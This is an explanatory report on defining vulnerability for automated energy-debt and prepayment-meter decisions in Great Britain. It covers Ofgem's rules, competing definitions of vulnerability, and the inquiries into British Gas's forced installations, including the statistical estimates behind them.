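# Defining vulnerability for automated energy debt and disconnection decisions

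## What happens when a household cannot pay its energy bill?

Energy debt is money that a household owes its gas or electricity supplier for energy it has already used. In Great Britain about 2 million electricity customers and 1.6 million gas customers were behind with their bills at the end of 2025, a little under 7% of the total. *Consumer Vulnerability Strategy* (2026), a progress report by Ofgem, Great Britain's energy regulator, gives these counts and puts household energy debt at a record £4.79 billion in early 2026. Suppliers collect the money in steps, from a first reminder to a meter that stops the supply when its credit runs out, and they use software for much of the work.

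Under British rules, suppliers must spare vulnerable customers the harshest of these steps. A trained visitor can try to judge who is vulnerable, but a computer program needs a condition it can check against data. It is not clear that anyone can write one that identifies the right households.

Suppliers have strong reasons to pursue what they are owed. Other customers pay for most bad debt, which is debt that a supplier will never recover. Energy UK's *Energy debt* (2026), a paper by the suppliers' trade association, puts the cost of debt at about £50 a year for a typical household that buys gas and electricity by direct debit, and about £140 for one that pays each bill as it arrives. Older debt is harder to collect. In 2024–25, the large suppliers in Energy UK's sample recovered 38% of debt less than a year old and 9% of older debt.

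### From a missed bill to a prepayment meter

A hypothetical couple rent a flat, have smart meters and pay for their energy after they use it. One of them loses work in October and the payments stop. The other has a chronic lung disease, which neither has mentioned to the supplier.

E.ON and Scottish Power told Ofgem that repeated failed payments, a cancelled direct debit or a long gap in payment automatically prompt them to contact the customer. According to the *Energy Debt Factsheet* from the fuel-poverty charity National Energy Action, the supplier should then try to understand the household's circumstances and offer an affordable repayment plan. In 2025, plans for customers not on prepayment lasted an average of about two years, at £12 to £14 a week for each fuel.

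In January 2026, 28% of households that had fallen behind on their energy bills, or had run out of credit because they could not afford more, reported no contact with their supplier. About 58% of customers who were behind had no repayment plan, up from 49% five years earlier, and those without one tend to owe the most. The National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, found in *Regulating water, energy and broadband to protect consumers in vulnerable circumstances* (2026) that customers with plans held only a quarter of total energy debt.

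Suppose the couple leave the letters unopened. They meet the "debt trigger" in Ofgem's *PPM Guidance (Safe and Reasonably Practicable)* (2023) once they have owed at least £200 on a fuel for three months, with no repayment plan in place or being set up. The supplier may then consider an involuntary installation, which moves them to a prepayment meter without their consent. The meter supplies energy only while it holds credit, and it can collect old debt from each top-up. Before going ahead, the supplier must try to reach the couple at least ten times, through several channels, and send trained staff to the home at least once to look for signs of vulnerability. A team separate from debt recovery must also review the case.

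The supplier must also check its Priority Services Register, which lists customers who need extra help and uses codes to record why, such as age, disability, long-term illness or having a young child. Registered customers get services such as priority on the phone and a password that proves a visiting engineer is genuine. Being on the register does not by itself rule out prepayment. The registers covered about 32% of electricity customers at the end of 2025.

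The legal test is whether prepayment would be "safe and reasonably practicable" for the household, judged mainly from the customer's perspective. The supplier checks whether someone in the home can reach the meter, work it and top it up, and whether anyone needs an uninterrupted supply for their health. In 2023 Ofgem added lists of circumstances in which a supplier cannot install a prepayment meter without the customer's agreement, or has to assess the household more closely first.

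Severe lung disease is on the forbidden list, which should protect the couple, but the register has no entry for them and nobody opens the door on the day of the visit. Under Ofgem's guidance, the supplier may then proceed if it makes reasonable attempts to assess vulnerability without the couple's help and writes to them again.

If the household has an older meter, the supplier applies to a court for a warrant to enter the home and fit a prepayment meter. According to Citizens Advice's *Stop your energy supplier moving you to prepayment*, the supplier gives at least 21 days' notice before applying, has 28 days to use the warrant, and gives about a week's notice of the visit. It can add a charge of up to £150 to the debt. The supplier may bring a locksmith. *Can your energy company force you to have a prepayment meter?*, a guide from the consumer group Which?, cites government figures of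 more than 65,000 prepayment meters installed under warrant in 2021 and more than 94,000 in 2022.

The couple have smart meters, so the supplier can switch them remotely from credit to prepayment mode after giving seven working days' notice. It can do this without entering the flat or bringing the case before a magistrate. Ofgem (2020) expected remote switching to make warrants unnecessary as smart meters spread. The 2023 rules restored some of the lost scrutiny by requiring a welfare visit whether the supplier uses a warrant or switches remotely.

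### Life on prepayment

Each newly switched meter starts with £30 of credit, which the couple must repay. After that, part of each top-up goes towards the old debt. The average deduction in 2025 was around £5 a week for each fuel, down from about £8 in 2022. Lower deductions leave more money for current use, but the debt takes longer to repay. The average repayment period on prepayment has reached 269 weeks for electricity and 276 for gas, more than five years.

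If the credit on a prepayment meter runs out, the supply stops. The industry calls this self-disconnection, and Ofgem's *Modification of the standard conditions of all gas supply licences* (2023) defines the term in the same way. The couple can ask for extra credit, repayable from later top-ups, and the supplier must try to contact them when it detects that their supply has stopped. They may also avoid an interruption by self-rationing, which means using less energy than they need for health or comfort in order to save money, for example by leaving the heating off. Self-rationing is much harder to detect. A smart meter can report a zero balance, but low readings may come from a household that is going cold or from one that is just thrifty. Ofgem's published statistics, *Debt and arrears indicators*, include self-disconnections only from 2022 and only for smart meters. Citizens Advice's *Future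 of Prepayment* reports that more people ask the charity for help with self-disconnection than did so before the energy crisis.

British suppliers can still disconnect a household, but they rarely do. In 2018, an Ofgem director told the consumer finance site MoneySavingExpert that suppliers had "almost stopped disconnecting customers". Prepayment replaced disconnection, and suppliers must now take all reasonable steps to recover charges through prepayment before disconnecting anyone. Many have also signed a voluntary promise never "knowingly" to disconnect certain homes, including those with children under six, as Ofgem's *Prepayment meters consumer guidance* explains. The word "knowingly" limits the promise to homes that the supplier knows qualify.

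In the United States, utilities commonly disconnect customers who do not pay. *Optimal Energy Rationing for Prepaid Electricity Customers* (Marathe and Roald, 2023) distinguishes between customers who are billed after they use electricity and those who prepay. Utilities must notify customers in the first group before disconnecting them, and being disconnected and reconnected can cost a household up to $75. The 1 to 2.5 million American accounts on prepayment have less protection, since the utility can disconnect them automatically and immediately when their credit runs out.

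In an ordinary American shutoff, the utility decides to disconnect a household and gives notice of the date, so someone can challenge the decision before it takes effect. When the British couple's credit runs out on a January night, nobody at the supplier makes a decision. The supplier last made a decision about their supply when it switched them to a prepayment meter, perhaps months earlier, so most of the protection has to apply at that point.

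### Where software comes in

Software used in this process can apply a fixed rule or a learned model. A fixed rule is a condition that a person wrote in advance, such as "£200 owed for three months and no repayment plan". A learned model is a formula that a computer has fitted to past cases, and only learned models are AI in the usual sense.

Most of the steps towards prepayment need only fixed rules. Checking an account against the debt trigger takes two comparisons and a check for an existing plan. E.ON and Scottish Power use similarly simple payment events to choose whom to contact. Learned models of a customer's propensity to pay exist, but none of the supplier practices that Ofgem described in 2026 uses one to choose whom to chase. Staff or a rule can issue the command to switch a meter remotely. The weekly deduction is a stored number, which may be a default if the supplier knows nothing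 about the household's budget.

Batching warrant applications doesn't require AI either, only a list of accounts that have passed the same checks. There is little evidence on how courts handled such lists. NimbleFins' *Energy firms could be forced to pay customers compensation*, an article on a price-comparison site, reports that magistrates signed off 30,000 warrants in one January, amid fears that they were approving huge groups without looking at each household. Ofgem halted involuntary installations soon afterwards, following press reports about British Gas.

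Suppliers are more likely to be using learned models to protect customers. Octopus and Good Energy run analytics on customers' emails and calls to flag possible vulnerability, British Gas is developing speech analytics, and So Energy is building a language-processing tool for the same purpose. These tools analyse what customers write or say, so they cannot flag the couple with the unopened letters, who have not been in touch. Ofgem acknowledges that such methods may work less well for customers who have little contact with their supplier.

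According to Ofgem's *Understanding AI in the energy sector*, written with the Energy Ombudsman, companies must tell customers when they use personal data for automated decisions, and should make it easy to reach a human. These rights help most when a household already suspects something has gone wrong.

### An instruction in two halves

Suppose a supplier sets its system to recover as much debt as possible while sparing vulnerable households. The amount recovered is the objective, which the system tries to maximise. Sparing vulnerable households is a constraint, so the system must do it even when breaking the constraint would recover more money. Let *r* be the debt the supplier would recover by switching a given household, let *x* be 1 if it switches that household and 0 if not, and let *v* be 1 if the household is vulnerable. The system should maximise the sum of *r* × *x* over all households,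 with *x* = 0 wherever *v* = 1.

The supplier can estimate *r* from its accounts. It cannot measure *v* directly, so it needs a measurable proxy, which in this invented example is an entry on the Priority Services Register.

| Household | Debt recovered by switching | Vulnerable in fact? | On the register? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £300 | Yes | Yes |
| B | £250 | Yes | No |
| C | £200 | No | Yes |
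| D | £150 | No | No |

With no constraint, the system switches all four households and recovers £900. If it had access to the third column, it would switch C and D and recover £350. It has access only to the fourth, so it switches B and D and recovers £400. Household B is a missed case, a vulnerable household that the system treats as not vulnerable. Household C is a false alarm, a household flagged as vulnerable when it is not. Perhaps the parents registered when their child was a baby, and the child is now twelve.

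The system with the faulty proxy scores £50 higher on its objective than the correct answer, because the missed case brings in £250 while the false alarm forgoes £200. A manager who tuned the system on financial results would therefore have a reason to look for false alarms like household C but no reason to look for missed cases like household B.

An objective can measure something other than money. Marathe and Roald designed a program that helps a prepaid household ration its electricity. It maximizes the share of time that each appliance is available when someone wants it, weighted by importance, while keeping the balance from running out. The weights are possible because the household ranks its own appliances, with the refrigerator first in the case study. A debt collection system has no comparable ranking from the people it sorts.

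Energy debt is measured closely, though the total depends on how overdue a bill must be to count. When Energy UK published its paper, the total was nearly £4.5 billion for bills more than 90 days overdue and about £5.5 billion counting from 30 days. The harm of losing supply has no agreed unit, so there is no standard way to compare a night without heating for someone with lung disease and the same night for someone recently bereaved. Often a customer's record does not even carry a flag. Energy UK estimates that about 70% of arrears by value comes from customers with no clear indicator of their circumstances, meaning that they neither receive a targeted bill discount nor have a recorded characteristic that rules out prepayment. Suppliers know exactly what these customers owe but have no figure for what losing supply would do to them. The trade body wants easier debt recovery, and the absence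 of these two flags does not show that a household can pay or that it can safely go without heat.

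## What does it mean to be vulnerable?

The absence of a vulnerability flag would be good evidence that a household is safe only if the flags covered everything that makes a household vulnerable. Ofgem's definition of vulnerability in suppliers' licences is much wider than any set of flags. It lists no qualifying conditions, and it covers a customer's situation as well as their personal characteristics.

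### The official definitions

In its 2025 strategy, Ofgem defines vulnerability as a situation, created by a customer's "personal circumstances and characteristics", in which at least one of these statements is true:

- the customer is significantly less able than a typical customer to protect or represent their own interests
- the customer is significantly more likely than a typical customer to suffer detriment, which is the regulator's word for harm
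- the detriment is likely to be more substantial.

In an earlier strategy, Ofgem wrote that personal circumstances "combine with aspects of the market" to create vulnerability. The current definition leaves out the market, as though vulnerability came only from the customer. In its accompanying guidance, however, Ofgem says that suppliers can cause vulnerability or make it worse, for example when someone on a low income has no internet access and cannot afford to phone. A programmer who worked from the definition alone would collect data about customers but none about the supplier's phone lines, letters or meters.

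To protect their interests, customers need to be able to understand a bill and pursue a complaint, among other things. Ofgem's risk factors for struggling with this include literacy difficulties, low confidence and not having English as a first language. Customers need the same abilities to tell a supplier that they are vulnerable, so the supplier's records are likely to miss many customers who lack them.

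Under Ofgem's wording, a customer can be vulnerable because harm is more likely than for a typical customer or because it is likely to be more severe. Suppose a typical customer has a 10% chance of a harm rated 4 for severity, and another customer has a 20% chance of a harm rated 1. Multiplying chance by severity gives an expected harm of 0.4 for the typical customer and 0.2 for the other. The other customer can still meet the licence definition because harm is twice as likely, but a program that ranked households by expected harm would place them below the typical customer.

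Ofgem does not quantify "significantly" or define the typical customer, whose circumstances also change over time. In early 2024, about 41% of adults found it difficult to afford their energy bills. As hardship spreads, the typical customer becomes worse off, so a household whose own position has not changed may no longer seem significantly worse off by comparison. A fixed standard, such as a minimum safe indoor temperature, would not depend on how other customers are doing.

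The Committee on Fuel Poverty, which advises the government, asked Ofgem to add financial vulnerability to its definition of vulnerability. Several charities and at least one supplier agreed, according to Ofgem's *Consumer Vulnerability Strategy Refresh*, which summarises the 67 responses to its 2024 consultation. Ofgem kept the definition "intentionally broad" and left financial vulnerability to its work on debt and affordability, though low income remains on its list of risk factors.

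The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates lenders and other financial firms, includes the firm's behaviour in its definition of vulnerability. Its *Guidance for firms on the fair treatment of vulnerable customers* (2021) defines a vulnerable customer as someone whose personal circumstances make them "especially susceptible to harm", particularly when a firm does not take appropriate care. The FCA places every customer on a spectrum of risk. Poor health, life events such as bereavement, low resilience to shocks and low capability (such as weak literacy or digital skills) all increase a person's risk.

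By the FCA's standard, 46% of UK adults had at least one characteristic of vulnerability in February 2020, and 53% did by October, during the pandemic. The FCA notes that not all of them will be vulnerable. A debt system that exempted everyone with such a characteristic would exempt about half the adults in the country. Such a broad definition makes more sense as guidance for designing products and training staff, which is how the FCA uses it. The FCA provides no checklist and suggests that firms avoid the word "vulnerable" when talking to customers.

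The FCA's 2025 review, *Firms' treatment of customers in vulnerable circumstances*, concluded that the regulator's guidance was still appropriate. *FCA urges firms to be clearer about support for vulnerable customers* (Tuahene, 2026) reported that when the regulator asked firms how they had adapted their products and services, many instead described how they identify vulnerable customers.

### Vulnerable to what, and to whom?

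The American legal theorist Martha Fineman thinks that law and policy should stop labelling particular groups "vulnerable". In *The Vulnerable Subject* (2008), she turned attention from individuals to the institutions that societies build to manage the vulnerabilities everyone shares. Anyone can fall ill or be injured, and everyone depends on institutions throughout life. In *Universality, Vulnerability, and Collective Responsibility* (2021), she argues that setting some people apart as vulnerable makes invulnerability look normal. She still supports specific remedies for specific harms, including emergency relief.

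A supplier that followed Fineman would examine its own arrangements before examining any customer. It would check how long a home stays warm after the credit runs out and how quickly anyone can get the supply back at night.

It would also face an objection from another legal scholar, Nina Kohn, who points out in *Vulnerability Theory and the Role of Government* that the theory does not indicate how to allocate resources among vulnerable people. A supplier with one welfare officer and two cold homes has to choose where to send the officer first. Fineman, in *The Vulnerable Subject and the Responsive State*, accepts that a state may favour some people if it does so openly and can justify it. The supplier could defend its choice on those terms, but it would still have to work out which home comes first.

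The political philosopher Robert Goodin argued in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) that a person is vulnerable to someone in particular, with respect to a particular interest. The duty to protect that person falls on whoever has the power to harm or help them, even if they never agreed to take it on. Under this definition, an energy supplier would consider what a household depends on it for and whether the household could get it elsewhere. A family with a wood stove depends less on its electricity supplier for heat than a family in an all-electric flat, even if both have the same illness and owe the same amount.

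Much of the later work comes from bioethics, because research ethics committees have to decide which participants in a medical study need extra protection. The philosopher Florencia Luna proposed that they think of vulnerability as a set of layers rather than a single label. Each layer is one way a person is exposed in a particular context, and layers come and go as the context changes. *Identifying and evaluating layers of vulnerability* (Luna, 2019) moves from the concept to its practical use. *Vulnerability in practice* (Victor, Luna and colleagues, 2022) considers what triggers a harm and how one harm can set off others. In energy debt, the trigger might be credit running out during a cold week. The customer then can't charge their phone, misses a shift and loses wages, which adds to the debt. To apply Luna's approach, a supplier would have to trace that sequence for each household, which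 takes far more information than a code on a register.

Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds classified vulnerability by its source in *Why bioethics needs a concept of vulnerability* (2012) and again in a 2014 book. Inherent vulnerability comes from having a body that needs warmth and can fall ill. Situational vulnerability comes from circumstances such as poverty, isolation or bereavement. Pathogenic vulnerability comes from a response that was meant to reduce harm but makes it worse.

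Suppliers already look for inherent and situational vulnerability when they ask about illness and income. To find the pathogenic kind, they would have to check whether their own safeguards make customers more vulnerable. Prepayment, which is meant to be milder than disconnection, can cause the same loss of supply for someone who cannot keep the meter topped up. Ofgem lists having a prepayment meter as a risk factor in its own right, so a supplier that switches a household to prepayment adds a risk factor that was not there when it assessed the household.

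### One person, two ways to repay

A hypothetical care worker lives alone in an all-electric flat. She earns a steady wage and owes £600 from a period of sick leave. She has recurrent depression, and about twice each winter she spends two weeks mostly in bed and stops opening letters or answering the phone. On prepayment, she would spend £5 a day, including her debt repayments, and top up by £30 at a time. The weekly repayments below are the 2025 averages.

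| | Prepayment meter | Payment plan by direct debit |
|---|---|---|
| Debt repaid each week | About £5 | £12 to £14 |
| What she must do while ill | Top up twice in two weeks | Nothing |
| What happens if she does nothing | £30 of credit runs out after six days | Her bank pays as usual |

A system that checked only what she could afford would choose the prepayment meter, because it takes less from her each week. But the meter could leave her without heating for eight days. Extra credit would help only if she asked for it or the supplier reached her.

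Her illness is the same in both columns. The danger comes from combining it with a meter that needs regular attention, so anyone who read her complete medical record without knowing how the meter worked would miss the danger. Goodin and Luna treat vulnerability as relational in this sense.

A market trader, by contrast, is paid in cash at irregular intervals. He tops up every day without difficulty, but a direct debit would often fail and his bank would charge him for it. Prepayment is riskier for the care worker and the plan is riskier for the trader, so no single vulnerability score can rank them correctly for both decisions.

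The earlier shorthand, in which *v* is 1 for a vulnerable household and 0 for any other, doesn't show how harm depends on the supplier's action and its timing. A fuller version would use *h*(*i*, *a*, *t*), the expected harm to household *i* if the supplier takes action *a* at time *t*. Ofgem's definition compares one customer with a typical customer. The supplier also needs to compare two actions for the same customer, *h*(*i*, prepayment, *t*) and *h*(*i*, plan, *t*). A household could be no more vulnerable than the typical customer and still be much safer on a plan, if prepayment would seriously harm the typical indebted customer too.

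Vulnerability can change over time. The care worker is well for most of the year, so a welfare officer who visited in October would find her capable and in work. Harm can also outlast its cause. Ofgem gives the example of someone who loses a job, builds up debt and remains vulnerable after finding new work. A supplier therefore needs to review its records, but it would be wrong to delete the care worker's entry just because she had recovered by spring.

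She is also at risk because several ordinary facts coincide. Her depression would threaten her supply much less if she lived with a partner who topped up the meter, and living alone would not threaten it if she were well. Ofgem's guidance lists 21 risk factors, depending on how one counts them, and says that harm tends to become more likely and more serious when a customer has more than one. Twenty-one factors can combine in 2,097,152 ways, which is too many to write a rule for each, and most combinations would have too few households to train a model on. Counting factors also works badly, since someone who rents privately in the countryside and has no internet access has three as well.

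Even a perfect estimate of *h* would leave a moral question unanswered. If the supplier knew that prepayment carried a 30% chance of leaving the care worker without heating for a week, someone would still have to decide whether recovering £600 justified that risk. The licence requires such a judgement when it permits a likelihood of detriment only where the detriment would be "reasonable in all the relevant circumstances". In symbols, *v* = 1 when *h* is above some threshold. More data can improve the estimate of *h* but can't show where the threshold should be. Researchers can test how well a measure captures its concept (its construct validity) only after someone has decided what the concept includes.

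### Should there be a list?

If vulnerability varies this much, a list of vulnerable groups looks crude. In *Situating Vulnerability*, a paper about companion chatbots, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue that better lists would not solve the problem, because every addition is justified and there is no natural place to stop. They imagine a 78-year-old user who lives alone, has heart failure and is grieving for a spouse. If the rules for older, ill and isolated people conflict, a system tends to apply either the strictest rule or whichever it matches first.

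Lists also record a changeable condition as if it were permanent. Staff may first use an entry as a reminder that someone might need more help, then come to treat it as a description of who that person is. Xu and colleagues think this stigmatises people and gives others an excuse to overrule them. They also draw on a 2004 research ethics paper by Carol Levine and colleagues, which found that using such categories to decide who gets protection restricts people who don't need it (false alarms) and excludes people who do (missed cases).

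The argument that lists are always incomplete applies fully to energy debt, where a list could easily omit the care worker. The argument that lists restrict people applies less well. A chatbot user on a list may lose features they want, but a household on Ofgem's list of those that suppliers cannot move to prepayment without consent loses no choices, because it can still ask for a prepayment meter. If several entries apply to a household, following the strictest gives it the most protection. The supplier and its other customers bear most of the cost of wrongly treating a household as vulnerable, although the household's debt may also grow.

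Stigma is still a problem, because people may avoid the Priority Services Register if they think it is for somebody else. One respondent to Ofgem's consultation said people still do not see it as a source of support for mental health problems.

Xu and colleagues propose that the system assess the situation in each conversation and let the assessment expire when the situation ends. Belonging to a group would raise the starting level of protection but would not decide the outcome. In their words, "groups indicate where to look; situations determine what to do". They concede that the main risk to children often does not show up in anything the children type. In those cases, group membership is the only warning.

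Energy suppliers have this difficulty with adults as well. A chatbot can use what the user has just written, but a supplier deciding whether to switch a meter may know only that a household is in debt and hasn't answered its letters. In such cases, group membership may again be the only warning. *Enriching the concept of vulnerability in research ethics* describes a similar problem in bioethics, where there is agreement that the field should move from categories to analysing types and sources of vulnerability, but no consensus on how to do this in practice.

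Companies can apply a list more consistently than a general standard. Two employees and a computer program will all agree on whether a customer is "over a certain age", but the employees could easily disagree about whether someone is "significantly less able" than a typical customer. Lists also make compliance easier to check, because an auditor can sample a supplier's files and count how many listed households it switched anyway. Under a general standard, the supplier can reply that it made a reasonable judgement in each case. Ofgem relies mainly on broad principles, but says it adds prescriptive rules where it has seen harm.

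A list also lets customers claim protection by telling the supplier on the phone that they have a listed condition, or by having an adviser do so, and the supplier has no discretion to refuse. An individual assessment usually requires the customer to explain the problem and persuade a stranger that it is serious. People who struggle to represent their own interests will do badly at this, and Ofgem's definition counts them as vulnerable for that reason. The assessor also works for the company trying to collect the debt. With a list, a public body makes the moral judgement in advance and in public, so others can read it and object.

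None of this makes a list complete, but it does suggest that being on the list should be enough to stop an involuntary installation, and that being absent from it should never be enough to permit one. Xu and colleagues' warnings apply most strongly when a program treats "not listed" as "not vulnerable", which is an easy mistake to build into software because both can appear as an empty field. To avoid it, the supplier has to pay someone to assess each unlisted household before acting, which also delays recovery of the debt.

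## What went wrong with forced prepayment meters in Britain?

Long before 2023, British suppliers had to assess each household individually under the "safe and reasonably practicable" test, and a magistrate had to approve each forced entry. Vulnerable households still ended up on prepayment meters. Several inquiries have since tried to establish how many households were affected and why nobody stopped it.

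### From the first warnings to the settlements

In 2018, external reviewers warned British Gas's managers about failings, and the company's own auditors warned them again in 2021. Ofgem's *Decision to close investigation into British Gas prepayment meter practices* (2026) describes late training, weak quality checks and an offshore contractor that performed poorly for several years. British Gas responded to both warnings, but Ofgem judged the response inadequate and found that the improvements did not last.

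The company kept using warrants, fitting about 23,000 prepayment meters this way in 2019, 8,000 in 2020, 21,000 in 2021 and 20,469 in 2022. Chris O'Shea, chief executive of its parent company Centrica, gave MPs these figures at a joint hearing in March 2023 (Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy Committee and Justice Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023).

On 1 February 2023, *The Times* published an undercover investigation of Arvato Financial Solutions, which collected debts for British Gas. A *Times* reporter had gone with Arvato's agents to the home of a single father of three. According to the BBC's *British Gas admits agents break into struggling customers' homes*, the agents checked that nobody was in, then worked with a locksmith to force their way in and fit a meter. The newspaper had also seen material about a mother with a disabled daughter and a woman with mobility problems. Chris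 O'Shea, chief executive of British Gas's owner Centrica, said nothing could excuse what had happened, and British Gas suspended installations under warrant.

The next day Ofgem (2023) told all suppliers to pause forced installations and opened an investigation into British Gas. On 6 February Lord Justice Edis, the senior judge who oversees how the courts in England and Wales run, stopped magistrates from hearing suppliers' applications for warrants to install the meters. Suppliers also agreed to stop remotely switching smart meters to prepayment. A code of practice followed in April 2023, and binding rules in November.

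Suppliers had to pass an independent audit before they could resume forced installations. Scottish Power, EDF and Octopus were the first to get permission, in January 2024, and *Directions from the Senior Presiding Judge and Chief Magistrate* (Edis, 2024) let the courts resume hearings that March. British Gas had not restarted when it settled with Ofgem on 15 May 2026.

Under the settlement, British Gas pays £20 million into a redress fund and writes off up to £70 million of vulnerable customers' debt. It also compensates customers affected between 2018 and 2021, and has already paid some of those affected in 2022 and 2023. Ofgem closed the case without a formal penalty, so the £20 million is not strictly a fine, though campaigners call it one. Centrica said the settlement would not change its 2026 financial guidance, according to AJ Bell's *Centrica's British Gas owes £20 million in redress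 after Ofgem probe*.

On 3 June, Ofgem also completed its review of the rest of the industry and a settlement with OVO over how the company monitored households already on prepayment. The settlement cost OVO just over £10 million, according to Nation.Cymru's *Ovo to pay out more than £10m over prepayment meter rule breaches*.

British Gas accepts that some installations were not safe or appropriate and that its safeguards did not work as intended. In February 2026, End Fuel Poverty Coalition's *Three years on* called the scandal unresolved because suppliers had resumed forced installations while the warrant process was under review. After the settlement, the coalition's coordinator, Simon Francis, said that British Gas had "knowingly" forced meters on customers, potentially including disabled people. Ofgem's published findings support the narrower charge that managers knew the process was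 failing, not that they knew a particular household was vulnerable and went ahead anyway.

### How many installations were wrong?

Ofgem hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) to audit a random sample of British Gas cases. PwC examined 383 of 202,617 "customer journeys" over the five years to February 2023. Each journey covers what happened to a customer whom British Gas switched remotely to prepayment or pursued with a warrant.

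In 40 of the 383 journeys (10.4%), British Gas had installed a prepayment meter, or left a customer on one, when it was not safe and reasonably practicable. In 32 (8.4%), the company could not show that it had made an adequate attempt to identify vulnerability. In 23 (6%), a warrant went ahead despite risk markers on the account and without an adequate risk assessment. One journey could fail in more than one way, so adding these numbers could count some journeys more than once.

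The 10.4% figure is subject to sampling error. If PwC drew a simple random sample, the standard error is √(0.104 × 0.896 ÷ 383), or about 1.6 percentage points. The 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors either side, from about 7.4% to 13.5%. Across all 202,617 journeys, that is roughly 15,000 to 27,000 wrongful cases, with a central estimate of about 21,000. Ofgem did not publish a total, but it said the results could reasonably be extrapolated.

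The range accounts only for sampling error, not for auditors misjudging a case or for vulnerabilities that nobody recorded. PwC found that in a substantial proportion of cases, British Gas's records were too poor to assess how much weight the company had given to safety.

The population also includes warrants that British Gas obtained but never executed. Many of the households named in those warrants never got a prepayment meter, so they could not count among the 40. The failure rate among households that did end up on prepayment must be higher than 10.4%. If half the sampled journeys had ended in prepayment, the rate among them would be about 21%. Ofgem's decision does not give the actual share.

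Centrica had already investigated the same company and reached a milder conclusion. Centrica's *Installation of prepayment meters under warrant* (2023), by its general counsel Raj Roy, covers 321 cases. *The Times* had attended or seen material on 49 of them, and Centrica picked the other 272 at random from installations in 2022. Compliance staff from elsewhere in the group reviewed the files, and an outside consultancy, Promontory, oversaw the work. Roy concluded that two customers should not have had a prepayment meter and found no evidence of systemic breaches.

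The files left more doubt than that conclusion suggests. In 13 cases they mentioned a vulnerability but did not fully explain why the agents had gone ahead, and in another 13 there was too little evidence for any finding. If all 26 were wrongful, the total would be 28 of 321, or 8.7%, within the range from PwC's sample. Much of the disagreement may therefore depend on how reviewers treat files that do not justify the decision. Roy's team also presumed that an installation was lawful if staff had followed company policy. Roy accepted that another reviewer could reasonably have decided some of the complicated cases differently.

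Ofgem's *Market compliance review* (2026) covers the other suppliers except OVO and Utilita, which Ofgem moved into separate investigations. Independent auditors checked the reviewed suppliers' practices. The suppliers then reassessed the relevant customers and identified 1,925 wrongful installations among more than 150,000 accounts.

| | Centrica's inquiry | PwC's audit for Ofgem | Ofgem's review of other suppliers |
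|---|---|---|---|
| Who assessed the cases | Centrica's compliance staff, with outside oversight | An outside auditor | The suppliers, after independent audits |
| Period | Mostly 2022 | Five years to February 2023 | 2022 to 2023 |
| Cases assessed | 321 | 383, sampled from 202,617 | More than 150,000 |
| Includes unexecuted warrants? | Random part: installations only | Yes | Not stated |
| Judged wrongful | 2 (0.6%) | 40 (10.4%) | 1,925 (about 1.3%) |

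The rate PwC found at British Gas is about eight times the rate at the other suppliers. Sampling error cannot explain the gap, since even the bottom of the range for British Gas is more than five times the other suppliers' rate. But the two exercises measured different things, so the gap does not show that British Gas was eight times worse.

The other suppliers judged their own cases and owed compensation for each wrongful installation they acknowledged. A supplier that had failed to record a customer's illness might also find nothing wrong when it reviewed the file. Leaving out two companies under investigation could have lowered the rate further. But PwC's sample reached back to 2018, and British Gas may have performed worse in some years than in others. Centrica's staff found a lower rate at British Gas than the other suppliers found for themselves. The rate can evidently vary greatly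 depending on who assesses the cases and what standard they use.

Ofgem concluded from its review that there were no "widespread" wrongful installations outside British Gas, and called the number of cases relatively low. That is a fair reading of 1,925 cases in 150,000, if the suppliers found nearly all of them. The same review identified 46,027 customers with a problem of some kind:

- 1,925 had a wrongful installation or an unsafe prepayment meter
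- 805 had a vulnerability that the supplier did not consider properly
- 9,933 received unfair treatment, such as misleading information or inappropriate charges
- 2,382 did not get enough help with their debt
- 30,982 were affected by a process that departed from the rules, usually without causing them much harm.

Something went wrong with about three in ten of the accounts reviewed, if each customer appears once and all were among those accounts. Suppliers paid £7 million in compensation, wrote off £13 million of debt and gave a further £55 million in hardship payments and debt relief.

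### Was the definition to blame?

Centrica interpreted "safe and reasonably practicable" narrowly. In Roy's report, the test covers whether a customer can physically and safely top up, not whether they can afford to. It would also rule out prepayment if losing supply created a serious and immediate risk to health and safety. On this reading, a family that could walk to the shop but couldn't afford to top up would usually be considered suitable for prepayment.

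When MPs asked O'Shea how British Gas identified vulnerability, he listed households with a child under five, someone over 85, or someone with a cognitive impairment such as dementia. The licence definition is far broader. O'Shea told the two committees that the official definitions had a "huge gap" because they did not cover financial vulnerability. British Gas was stricter than its licence in one respect, because it considered everyone in the household and the licence referred only to the customer.

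By May 2023 British Gas had also permanently excluded 75,000 customers from the warrant process because prepayment would probably not be safe or practicable for them. They owed £90 million, an average of £1,200 each, which Roy described as effectively unrecoverable. The exclusions show that the company could apply a vague standard to customers it knew about, and that doing so was expensive.

A clearer definition would not have helped in many of the cases that went wrong. In 23 of PwC's sampled journeys, the risk was already marked on the account. Elsewhere, some suppliers did not automatically exclude customers listed on the Priority Services Register as medically dependent on electricity, although other checks usually stopped those installations. Any sensible definition of vulnerability would include these customers. In its market review, Ofgem attributed most wrongful installations to human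 error or poor quality control, with staff not following their own company's procedures and nobody catching the mistake.

The definition probably mattered more for households that were never counted. PwC, Centrica and the other suppliers all looked for breaches of the old test. Under Centrica's reading of that test, a household going without heating only because it could not afford to top up might not have counted as a breach. A low number of breaches therefore does not mean few people were harmed.

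### What the supplier did not know

British Gas often knew very little about the people it was pursuing. Some had run up debts of several thousand pounds over years without the company learning their names. Roy wanted the government to share more data with suppliers so they could tell which customers to leave alone.

British Gas obtained about 92,500 warrants in 2022. Roughly 34,000 cases ended before a visit, for reasons including a payment agreement, a change of tenant and a newly discovered vulnerability. Agents went to about 58,300 properties. In around 4,000 of these cases, the company identified a vulnerability after it had the warrant and did not go ahead. Neither the company, when it checked its records, nor the court, when it approved entry, had identified these households as vulnerable.

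The 4,000 includes only the missed cases that someone later caught. According to Roy, about a quarter of the 20,469 meters went into properties that were vacant at the time, where agents had no one to question. Some of those homes had no occupants, but others may have had residents who were out, as with the single father in the *Times* story.

Richburns, another debt collection company, found vulnerability far more often. Its chief executive, Les Johnston, told the two committees that its agents walked away from 25% of the warrants they acted on because they found a vulnerable person. For British Gas, the equivalent figure is about 7% of visits. The two companies may have visited different kinds of household or counted different things, but some agents could also have checked for vulnerability more carefully than others.

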